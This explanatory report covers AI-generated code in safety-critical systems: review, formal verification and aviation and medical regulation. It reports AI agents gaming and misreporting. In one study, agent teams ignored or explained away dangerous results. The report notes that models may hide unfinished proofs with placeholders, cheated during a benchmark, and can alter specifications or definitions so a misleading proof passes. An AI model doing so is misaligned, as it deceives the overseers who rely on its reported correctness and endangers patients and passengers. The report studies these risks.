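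Experienced reviewers also disagree. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, whether each of 50 generated programs was secure. They agreed on only 33. One judged 30 programs secure and the other 17, mainly because the second was stricter. The reviewers in Firouzi and Ghafari's study agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 108 programs, but they only had to look for one named weakness in each. The studies used different people and programs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that reviewers will answer more consistently when asked a specific question, such as "what happens if this sensor stops responding?", than when simply asked to approve the code.

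None of these studies measured how reviewers perform as the volume of code grows, but a hypothetical example shows how review can fall behind. If an engineer can carefully review 200 lines an hour for four hours a day, a coding agent that writes 8,000 lines overnight creates ten days of work. The team can add reviewers, slow the agent down or review less carefully, and the last option has no immediate downside. Livshits notes that developers who rely heavily on AI tend to accept all changes by default, which makes the human the weakest part of the process.

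### Agents checking other agents

One response to the shortage of reviewers is to have a model check the code. Blain and Noiseux returned 89 flawed programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models correctly identified 70 of the programs as vulnerable. Because every program in the test was flawed, a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. A useful reviewing agent must also recognise sound code, which this test did not measure.

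A team of agents can also behave less safely than a single agent using the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals so they could see which one the agents gave up. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers.

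With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for the other two models. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore cannot assume that a model whose teams do well on one project will do well on the next.

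Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The agents in a team usually worked on their own modules and were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they found fewer of its dangerous results. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Differences in testing for, finding and trying to fix these problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news task, these differences consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

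Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Having a lead made the team more likely to test the complete program and fix the problems it found. The specification did not increase testing, but it seems to have made the agents' decisions more cautious.

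The experiments covered only Claude models and measured how agents chose between conflicting goals, not how well they found coding faults. A certified project would also need someone other than the safety lead to check fixes independently, because the lead may have written them.

### Arguments that the system is safe

Some researchers want models to help write assurance cases, like the one that the FDA recommends for infusion pumps. These documents are expensive to write and can run to hundreds of pages. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), by two NASA researchers, found 14 works that proposed using models to write parts of an argument, translate it into formal logic or suggest "defeaters", which are reasons why the argument might be wrong.

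Eight of the works tested whether this was effective, but Graydon and Lehman found the tests unconvincing. Some quizzed a model on the notation for assurance arguments, which it could have learned from manuals online. Others checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one, the model fully identified more than half of the defeaters for an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. The examples were small, and they were older than the models, so they may have been in the training data. Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was no evidence that the models could handle full safety arguments.

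Graydon and Lehman were more concerned about how the tools would change people's work. An engineer who writes a safety argument has to think about how the system could fail. Supervising a model's draft is a different task, and nobody knows how well people do it. If most of the effort goes into the thinking, generating the text saves little. If engineers skip the thinking because the draft looks complete, the system may become less safe. Graydon and Lehman also suggested comparing the models with cheaper aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

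This was a review of early studies, not an experiment, and models have improved a lot since May 2025. Better drafts would weaken the objection about the models' ability but could make supervision harder, because the remaining mistakes would be less obvious. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, points out that people find this work difficult too. Bloomfield expects that engineers, who must now justify using AI, will eventually have to justify not using it.

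### Whether heavy testing can replace reading the code

Some programmers have responded to the shortage of reviewers by no longer reading the code. In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming book *Clean Code*, said his strategy was "to not read any of the code written by my agents", which he called the only way to benefit from their productivity. He relied instead on many automated checks, including unit tests, test coverage measurements and mutation testing, in which a tool plants small mistakes in the code to see whether the tests detect them. Seemann (2026) notes in *Releasing AI-generated software* that Martin has since backed away from this approach.

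Seemann initially doubted that people could know whether code they hadn't read was correct, but then reflected that reading had never guaranteed it either. Reviewers miss faults, and test writers forget cases. He argues that an automated process only has to be better than the human one, not perfect. He sees no inherent barrier to that, but does not claim that anyone has achieved it.

The argument is reasonable for software whose faults are easy to notice and repair. It is harder to apply to a reactor protection system, because a team would need a great deal of evidence to show that rare, dangerous failures had become less common. Livshits similarly points out that an automated search for security flaws may find nothing because it never reached the unusual sequence of events that exposes the flaw.

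Extra checks also help less if they share a mistake. Mutation testing shows whether tests detect deliberate changes to the code, but tests based on the same misreading of the requirements as the code can detect every change and still pass code that behaves incorrectly. A team that wants to read less code therefore needs people to check the requirements and expected test results especially carefully.

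Seemann also asks who would be responsible when a fault gets through. A court cannot imprison a language model, but it can hold whoever approved the release accountable, whether or not they read the code.

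## Proving generated code correct

Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. The proof holds for every input the specification covers, including those no team has time to test. Experts have proved small, critical programs correct for decades, but few projects could afford the skilled labour. Language models can now write many of the proofs.

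### How a checker accepts or rejects a proof

A person writes the specification or approves one that a model drafted. A model then writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. A proof checker, a conventional program that applies fixed logical rules, accepts or rejects the proof. If it rejects the proof, the model can use the error message to try again.

Suppose an infusion pump needs a function that decides how much of a requested dose it can deliver without exceeding the patient's limit. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, it could look like this:

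```
method NextDose(requested: int, delivered: int, limit: int)
    returns (dose: int)
  requires 0 <= requested && 0 <= delivered <= limit
  ensures 0 <= dose <= requested
  ensures delivered + dose <= limit
{
  if requested <= limit - delivered { dose := requested; }
  else { dose := limit - delivered; }
}
```

All amounts are whole numbers of micrograms. The "requires" line is the precondition, which the rest of the program must make true before it uses the function. Here, the request must not be negative and the pump must not already have exceeded the limit. The "ensures" lines are the postcondition, which the function must then make true. The dose must be between zero and the requested amount, and it must not take the total over the limit.

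The proof has two cases. If the request fits within the remaining allowance, the pump delivers all of it and the total stays within the limit. Otherwise the pump delivers the remaining allowance, so the total equals the limit. That allowance can't be negative, because the precondition requires the amount delivered so far to be at most the limit. Every request falls into one of the two cases, so testing individual values is unnecessary.

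Dafny can verify a function this short without help. It turns the code and specification into logical conditions and passes them to a solver. Verus, a tool for Rust, works similarly. In Lean and Rocq, two other proof systems, the model usually writes out the proof steps and a small program called the kernel checks them. Long programs are harder to verify in all of these systems. The hardest part is often finding a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop, such as "the running total equals the sum of the doses so far".

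Now suppose the model's code compares the request with the whole limit instead of the remaining allowance. With a limit of 20, 15 already delivered and a request for 10, the pump would deliver 10 and bring the total to 25. To complete the proof, the model would have to prove that the new total is within the limit using only the fact that the request is. It might invent a rule to justify this step and explain it persuasively, but the checker accepts only a valid derivation of the rule, and none exists. An invented step therefore wastes time but does not produce a false proof, as long as the checker works.

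Most proof languages also have placeholders, such as "sorry" in Lean, that let people leave a step unfinished. A model could use one to make an incomplete proof look complete, so a project has to reject any proof that contains one.

The checker offers no such protection against a wrong specification. A function that always returns zero satisfies the one above, because zero never exceeds the request or takes the total over the limit. The checker would therefore accept a pump that never delivers the drug. The engineer could fix this by requiring the dose either to equal the request or to bring the total up to the limit. Even then, the specification would not require amounts to be in micrograms. If another part of the program supplied the limit in different units, the proof would still be valid but the dose would be wrong.

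### From single functions to real projects

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked them to write both the code and a proof that it meets the specification, a task they call vericoding. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. They usually had five attempts at each task and saw the error messages between attempts. Adding a description in English made no significant difference.

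One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of zeros and ones. The specification requires only that the result be a list of zeros and ones whose value is the sum of the two inputs, and doesn't explain how to add them. It also defines the first digit as the ones place, so the list 1, 1, 0 means 3, although most people would read it as 6. An engineer who overlooked that definition could use a function that had been proved correct and still get wrong answers.

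The gap between the languages partly reflects how much work their tools automate, but the tasks also differed. Of the 6,368 Lean tasks left after quality checks, 4,006 came from a collection that the researchers did not translate into the other two languages, and some of those require several functions to work together. The rates are also more than a year old, and models were already improving quickly. The success rate on the narrower job of proving existing Dafny code had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

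Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the translated specifications and found a handful with trivial solutions, like the pump that always returns zero. In some cases, a model had dropped a condition while translating the specification from another language. In others, the original specification did not capture everything in the English description. A passing proof therefore does not always show that the code behaves as intended, even in a benchmark that researchers have checked.

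Real projects are harder because each proof depends on many others. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and keeps the programs running on it separate. A pump maker could use a microkernel to stop a fault in the network software from corrupting the dosing software. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Its proof has roughly 200,000 lines and originally took experts about 20 person-years.

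Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model on explanations of the steps in existing seL4 proofs, then tested it on 660 seL4 theorems whose proofs they had excluded from the training material. Their system, AutoReal, proved 341 of them (51.67%). The best earlier result, 27.06% by GPT-4, was on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the two results are not directly comparable. AutoReal also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three other security projects.

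The AutoReal model has only seven billion parameters, so a company could run it on its own modest hardware without sending design data to an outside service. Small models tend to write less secure code, but that matters less when a checker examines every proof. A weaker model will leave more theorems unproved, but the engineers will know which ones. However, the researchers gave AutoReal the relevant definitions and previously proved facts with each theorem. In a new project, someone would have to work those out first.

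Proving theorems one at a time is also easier than building a complete verified program. According to Situational Intelligence's summary, *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build complete software projects, with both the implementation and the machine-checked proof. This is closer to what a device maker would need, because a change that makes one function easier to prove can break an assumption in another.

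In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) also had the agents write the specifications. The agents studied existing code, decided what it should do and proved theorems about it in Lean, with almost no human involvement. Across three real codebases, they proved more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are stronger evidence than the number of theorems, because engineers can reproduce a bug, while a theorem may be true but unimportant. If the agents mistook a fault for intended behaviour, they could have written it into the specification and proved the faulty code correct.

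Some projects prove facts about a copy of the software instead of the software itself. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents rewrite in Lean parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code. The agents compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November 2026 the project had covered 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, and produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

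The proofs cover every input to the Lean copies, but only tests connect the copies to the C code that people run. If the two differ on a rare input that the tests missed, the proof will not reveal it. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a similar proof, about a model of a blockchain program, that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fee. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in 2025. The company now expects that agents could cut this to less than one, but it has not repeated the work.

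### Anthropic and Theorem's proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, avoided the problem of copies by proving facts about compiled programs. Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries for the project, which Anthropic describes in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

The libraries all take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a library's entry point and checks for crashes. The team turned the expected outcomes of these existing tests into formal specifications, so nobody had to work out from scratch what each library should do.

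EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 entry points, that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes. It does not crash, make a memory-safety error or fail an assertion (a check that stops the program when one of the programmer's assumptions is false). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could try only a tiny fraction of them.

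The proofs total 180 million lines, according to both Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). OpenNET also gives a figure of about 600,000 lines for each compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions. If each of the 239 entry points had its own program, proofs of that length would total only about 143 million lines. The 600,000 may be a typical length that some proofs far exceeded, or the 180 million may include other proofs.

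By either figure, there are more than 30 lines of proof per machine instruction. That is far too many for people to review, but they don't have to, because Rocq's kernel checked the proofs against the specifications. Proof length is also a poor measure of how much Claude proved, since a clumsy proof can be much longer than an elegant one of the same fact.

Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. The bugs included logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Attempting a proof can expose such bugs because a proof cannot succeed if any input violates the claim being proved. Where Claude had to repair a program, the proof applies only to the repaired version and does not protect devices that still run the old one.

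Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. The material it is publishing includes the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications for those it could not prove correct. It has invited others to verify the results.

The guarantees apply only to a model in which each program runs alone on a RISC-V processor under Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and only one thread, so it never does two things at once. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) and faulty hardware among the risks that remain. A pump with an ARM processor would run different machine code, so its maker would need a new proof.

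A library can also satisfy the no-crash property without doing its job. For example, a decompression library could reject every file with an error message and never crash. The team proved a stronger property for the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, which is that it conforms to the format's published definition.

Most of this was existing code, but the project also included a new interpreter for part of the Python language, which Claude wrote in Rust. The team used Verus to prove that the interpreter followed Python's rules. Because Python has no precise official definition to prove against, the team also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 mismatches, which OpenNET says were known edge cases. A device maker would also lack a precise definition when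 replacing an old controller whose exact behaviour nobody had written down.

### Signal's encryption and tools for critical software

Google DeepMind has used a similar method to prove more specific security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging app's encryption (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). The proofs cover authentication, which lets each side confirm who it is talking to, and forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. They also cover post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after an attacker has obtained its keys, and the secrecy of the initial handshake, in which two devices agree on their first key.

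In AlphaProof Code, an agent writes the specifications with guidance from people. Other agents then work on the proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification. Separating specification from proof matters because weakening the claim is often the easiest way to finish a difficult proof.

The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof about the library's machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of how the processor's instructions behave. This greatly reduces what people must review, but the trusted lines are still about three times as long as seL4's C code.

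*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a comparable result for x86, the instruction set used by most desktop computers and servers. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 used language models, with guidance from human experts, to prove how a complete Linux program behaves from start to finish, including the standard C library built into it. Leip says x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V, but far more deployed systems use it.

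None of these three projects involved aircraft, medical or reactor software. AdaCore's product, which pairs generated code with formal proof, is aimed more directly at such software. It uses SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language in which programmers write preconditions and postconditions alongside the code. SPARK's proof tool can show that a program has no integer overflows or out-of-range array indexes, even if nobody has specified the program's behaviour in detail. Engineers have used SPARK in critical systems for many years, which makes it a natural choice for checking a model's output. But AdaCore is a vendor describing its own product, and SPARK's long record doesn't show how well models write SPARK code.

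### When the specification is wrong

MCAS, a function Boeing added to the 737 MAX, is the best-known recent example of software that followed flawed requirements. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

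The software did broadly what its requirements said. If someone had formally specified that a high reading should trigger a nose-down command, a proof could have confirmed that the code met the specification, and both aircraft would still have crashed. Preventing the crashes would have taken a different requirement, for example that no single failed sensor may cause repeated nose-down commands. Boeing's safety assessment had also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly, which no proof about the code could have tested.

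A model can also make a specification misleading, by accident or to get a proof accepted. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with seven small Lean files, all of which build. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another that 1 is a prime number. Automated checks can catch three of these six tricks, the ones that use placeholders, added assumptions or a way of skipping the kernel. The other three alter definitions or types so that the statement doesn't mean what it seems to. They passed every automated check, including one by a separately written kernel, and only a person who read the definitions would notice.

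The same thing could happen in a pump project if an agent defined "within the limit" so that it was always true. The theorem would look right and the checker would accept it. A reviewer therefore has to read the definitions behind the theorem as well as the theorem itself.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to write. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalise some of the company's software. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. They accept that the bugs were real, but say that a process run entirely by a model does not yet establish that the code is correct. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the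 examples from Lean and the vericoding benchmark support it.

Models may also be able to write good specifications when a problem is already clearly described. According to ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research, a 2026 evaluation found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in the CLEVER benchmark. The benchmark's own scoring, which compares a specification with a reference version, also accepted 81.3%. The pump requirement about a maximum dose is less clear, because it doesn't say what should happen when a sensor fails or the battery runs out. To translate it into logic, a model has to choose an answer, and a doctor may disagree with its choice.

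Writing a formal specification exposes some of the choices that English requirements leave open. A team that developed collision-avoidance software for a drone found two gaps in its requirements when it checked a logical model of them. An English requirement can leave out what happens when a reading is missing, but a formal one often forces the engineer to decide. This works only for situations that the model includes. If the model leaves out sensor failure, the proof tool will not flag the omission.

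Engineers can also avoid detailed specifications by proving general properties, as Anthropic and Theorem did. Almost no program should write past the end of a buffer, so this property is easy to specify correctly. This makes proof particularly useful against the memory errors and integer overflows common in C. Dose limits and the order of a reactor's shutdown steps still need specifications that experts in those fields have checked.

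### What a proof takes for granted

Every proof has a trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes to be correct. This includes the proof checker, the hardware and usually the compiler. A fault in the checker could cause it to accept an invalid proof, and a fault elsewhere in the base could make the program misbehave even though the proof is sound.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives an example of the first kind. The security company found a bug in Lean that made a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem appear to pass. Anthropic's genuine formal proof is 13 million lines long. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and version 4.34 fixes it. The bug does not show that any earlier proof was wrong, but a project that relied on an affected version would have good reason to recheck its proofs with the corrected version.

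Bugs in a proof checker matter more when a model writes the proofs, because a model that keeps trying until something passes might find one by accident, while a person has little reason to look for one. Bursuc and colleagues had to add tests for several ways models cheated during their experiments. A second, independently written checker provides some protection because it is unlikely to have exactly the same bug.

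The article *log who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, reports a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. Fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed the overflow. The proof about zlib did not cover the runtime. An attacker could exploit an overflow there as well as one in the program itself, so a device maker would have to examine the runtime as carefully as any unproved component.

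Proving facts about compiled machine code removes some of these assumptions. In particular, the proof doesn't have to assume that the compiler translated the code correctly, as a proof about C source code normally does. Leip says this greatly reduces the trusted base and makes it possible to verify programs regardless of their language or compiler. However, it adds the assumption that the formal description of the processor is accurate. If the description gives the wrong result for one rarely used instruction, every proof that depends on that instruction may be wrong. Tests against real processors can find such mistakes, and many projects can reuse the corrected description.

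#### Timing and hardware

Most proofs about what a program calculates do not establish how long it takes. A proof might show that a reactor protection program always issues a shutdown command when pressure exceeds the limit, but the command is useless if it comes too late. Engineers can calculate an upper bound on the running time if they have a detailed model of the processor, including how long it waits for memory. Even Anthropic's guarantee that a program exits normally does not establish whether it will exit within a tenth of a second.

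Interrupts raise a similar difficulty. Formal verification reportedly exposed the interrupt fault that could make the pump controller miss a dose, so proofs can cover interrupts, but only if the engineers include them in the model. The single-threaded model that Anthropic and Theorem used would not be enough for such a controller.

Hardware can also change a correct program's behaviour. Radiation occasionally flips a bit in memory, and aircraft are exposed to more radiation at high altitude than devices on the ground. A proof normally assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stored there. Designers protect against these errors with error-correcting memory and redundant computers. They can then prove that the software responds correctly when one computer disagrees with the others, but not that the computers will fail independently.

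#### Parts proved separately

Large systems usually combine proved and unproved code. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, shows the danger of reusing a component outside the conditions its designers assumed. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, whose engineers had worked out that a speed-related value would always fit into a 16-bit number. This was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different path. The value became too large, and the rocket was lost less than a minute after launch.

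That assumption was effectively a precondition. The pump function also has one, which requires the amount already delivered to be no more than the limit. Suppose the pump has delivered 15 micrograms when a doctor lowers the limit to 10. The proof tool will reject calling code written in Dafny unless that code rules out this case before using the function, but unproved C code can call the function without checking.

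A C version of the function might store these amounts as 32-bit numbers that cannot be negative. Subtracting 15 from 10 would then give 4,294,967,291. The function would treat this as the remaining allowance and approve the next request in full, although the patient had already received too much.

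## What regulators and standards require when a model writes the code

A test result or a proof helps a manufacturer only if the regulator accepts it as evidence. Limited searches found no binding rule in aviation, medicine or nuclear power specifically for code that a language model wrote. Manufacturers therefore have to apply rules that committees wrote before these models existed, with compilers and conventional code generators in mind.

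### Qualifying the tool

A team that wants to use a tool's output without checking it must first qualify the tool. In aviation, DO-178C determines when a tool needs qualification, and a companion document, DO-330, sets out the process. Qualification is needed because a defect in a compiler or code generator could introduce an error into the flight software, as Aerospace Testing International explains.

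DO-178C has three criteria for the harm a tool could do. Criterion 1 applies when the tool's output becomes part of the flight software, so the tool could insert an error. Criterion 2 applies when a verification tool could miss an error and the team also uses its results to justify skipping other work. For example, a team might replace a manual review for overflows with an analyser, then use the analyser's clean report to justify running fewer tests with extreme values. Criterion 3 applies when the tool could miss an error but the team skips only the check that the tool automates.

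The criterion and the software's assurance level together determine one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and justifies skipping other work | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
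| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-1, the tool's maker has to develop it about as rigorously as Level A flight software, with requirements, trace links and coverage measurements for the tool itself. TQL-5 requires no information about how the maker built the tool. The team writes down what it will use the tool for and shows that the tool does this in the team's own environment.

If nobody checked the Level A code a language model wrote, the model would have to be qualified at Tool Qualification Level 1 (TQL-1). Its developer would have to trace the model's requirements through a design to the parts that implement them, but training sets the model's weights, and no weight implements a particular requirement.

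Version changes make this harder, because qualification applies to a specific version of a tool. When the maker of a conventional generator changes one translation rule, it can work out which outputs are affected and repeat only some of the tests. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report commissioned by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains why this doesn't work for trained models. Retraining a model to correct one error can alter its behaviour on every input, and for all but the simplest models nobody can predict how. As de Moura and colleagues found, newer coding models can bring back old flaws. A company using a commercial service may also have no control over when the version changes.

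A model's output also varies. A conventional generator produces the same code from the same design every time, so a passed test shows what the tool will do with that design in future. If a model can produce different code for the same request, a passed test shows only that one version was right.

A company can avoid some of these problems by downloading a model, keeping its file unchanged and setting the model to choose the most probable token each time. This makes the output largely repeatable. However, an engineer who rewords a requirement may still get different code, and no set of tests covers every wording. There is also still no trace from requirements to the model's weights.

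According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, DO-330 is not specific to one industry, and car makers can use its process under their own standard, ISO 26262. A pump or reactor supplier could also use it, but regulators would not have to accept the result.

### Leaving the tool unqualified

The alternative to qualifying the tool is to verify everything it produces. Aviation projects already do this with most compilers, testing the compiled program instead of qualifying the compiler.

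EASA applied the same reasoning to AI in a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur. According to EASA (2026), tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not require qualification. Where people rely on an output for safety without this verification, EASA recommends qualifying the tool, with more rigour for higher risks. EASA offered the paper as a contribution to international discussion, not as a rule, and discussed AI-based tools in general without mentioning code. An applicant would still need EASA's agreement for a particular project.

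To fully verify a generated Level A function, the team would have to compare the code with its low-level requirements, trace it to them, check it against the coding standard, test it from the requirements and achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Reviewing only a sample of the functions would leave the rest unverified, and the team would again have to consider whether the model needs to be qualified as a tool.

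"Independently" is harder to interpret. DO-178C lets a tool replace the second person in an independent check. EASA's paper does not settle whether an engineer who prompts a model and then reviews the result counts as the code's author. The cautious answer is yes, because the engineer worded the request and could bring the same misunderstanding to the review.

Under these rules, a model that writes code can be easier to use than one that checks it. If people verify all the generated code, the model that wrote it needs no qualification. If a second model replaces their review, nobody verifies that model's output, so it must be qualified to at least TQL-5. The team would have to state which faults the model reliably detects and show that it does so. This could be hard, as Blain and Noiseux's test suggests: the models failed to recognise 19 of 89 flawed programs. A team can still use an unqualified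 model as an extra reviewer, as long as the team also performs the required review.

*BWB and AI*, by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, forecasts that the FAA will require independent verification of any AI-generated result that an applicant uses to show compliance. It lists AI-generated safety assessments and verification results among the things the FAA would not accept on their own. JDA, which advises applicants, describes the FAA's policy as "not yet codified".

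### What EASA and the FAA have published about AI

Most of the regulators' work concerns AI that runs in an aircraft or helps controllers and crews. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposed rules cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA will add generative AI later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

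In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, the guidance that precedes its formal rules. The announcement (EASA, 2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation as additions, and does not mention tools for writing software. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of the 239-page draft, notes that its definition of AI includes large language models. The draft also allows some use of off-the-shelf models, but strictly limits how critical the application may be.

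The draft's levels of AI depend on how much authority the user hands over, from background analysis to full control with no human involved. These levels make sense for a system that operates during a flight but fit a coding agent poorly, because the agent finishes its work long before take-off and its mistakes remain in ordinary code. Neither EASA's announcement nor the blog post discusses AI-based tools, so the Kuala Lumpur paper is the clearer public guide to EASA's thinking about them.

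The FAA accepts DO-178C and DO-330 through an advisory circular, so the same route is open to American applicants. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is mainly about how to assure AI in aircraft. It also covers using AI to improve safety work, including system development and testing. The roadmap is a plan and creates no new requirements. The searches found no FAA policy on flight software written by a language model.

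Two of the roadmap's principles are still relevant. The FAA wants to use existing aviation requirements except where they prove inadequate, which favours treating generated code like any other code. It also wants AI treated as a computer or algorithm, not as a human, and holds the designer responsible for the system. An applicant that follows this principle could hardly count a second model as the second person in an independent review, or blame the model for a fault.

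The FAA's other AI announcements concern the agency's own use of AI and don't set rules for applicants. *Generative AI Tools and Services* (FAA, 2024) restricts what the agency's employees may use. In November 2026, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the agency was exploring AI for certifying new kinds of aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*).

An industry standard on AI, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also in development. ELISA, a project that promotes the safe use of Linux in critical systems, lists its planned publication as the end of 2026. The standard's working title refers to aeronautical products "implementing AI", which describes a model inside the product, so conventional code written by a model appears to fall outside its scope. The final text could still address development tools.

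### Medical devices

IEC 62304 has no equivalent of the five tool levels. It requires the manufacturer to plan the work, write requirements, verify the software, manage risks, control versions and resolve problems. For classes B and C, the manufacturer must also control any tool or setting that could affect the software, such as the compiler version. A coding model and the standing instructions engineers give it would reasonably fall under this requirement. These classes also require a procedure for identifying common defects, which could cover the omission of protections that models tend to leave out.

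The standard has separate duties for "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP), which includes off-the-shelf components and earlier software that lacks adequate development records. A prototype that a doctor generated last year could fall into the second group. Code that engineers generate within a controlled project is more naturally their own work, so they would have to produce the full set of records for it.

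#### Whether the FDA could clear such code

Innolitics, which earns money by helping manufacturers obtain FDA clearance, says many regulatory consultants think a device built from AI-generated code cannot be cleared. They object that the code is too opaque, depends on unverified packages and lacks links to requirements. Innolitics disagrees, arguing that compliance depends on the evidence about the code and that no code is compliant in itself, even if people wrote it.

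Innolitics supports this with precedents. IEC 62304 never specified the order or pace of the work, and the FDA has cleared devices whose makers worked in short cycles, although manufacturers once assumed that the FDA would accept only projects that finished each stage before starting the next. Innolitics also counts 963 AI-enabled products among the 2,589 stand-alone software devices that the FDA cleared between 2016 and April 2026.

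The first precedent is fairly persuasive because the FDA accepted the same evidence from a new way of working. The count of AI-enabled products is much less relevant, since it covers products that contain AI, whether or not AI wrote their code. Innolitics does not identify a cleared device with AI-written code.

Innolitics describes a hypothetical program that looks for early heart failure in readings from a wearable monitor. Cardiologists have generated a prototype that works on their test data but has no error handling or documentation. Innolitics would first write down what the program should do and analyse the hazards. It would then surround the original code with a "wrapper" that rejects bad inputs, handles crashes and checks that outputs are within expected bounds. Finally, it would replace insecure packages, test the whole program and link each requirement to a risk control and a passing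 test.

The wrapper would catch an impossible output but not a plausible wrong one. If the program reports "no heart failure" for a patient who has it, the wrapper would accept the answer because it is within bounds. Only tests against reliable diagnoses would show how often the program makes such errors. Engineers who derive requirements from an existing prototype can also end up specifying its mistakes as intended behaviour.

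Innolitics agrees that nobody should ship the prototype as it is, but the two views differ on whether engineers can add the missing evidence more cheaply than they can rewrite the code. It seems plausible that adding the evidence is cheaper for a small program whose failure could do only modest harm. This is less plausible for class C software, which needs a detailed design for every unit, because the team would have to reconstruct a design that may never have existed.

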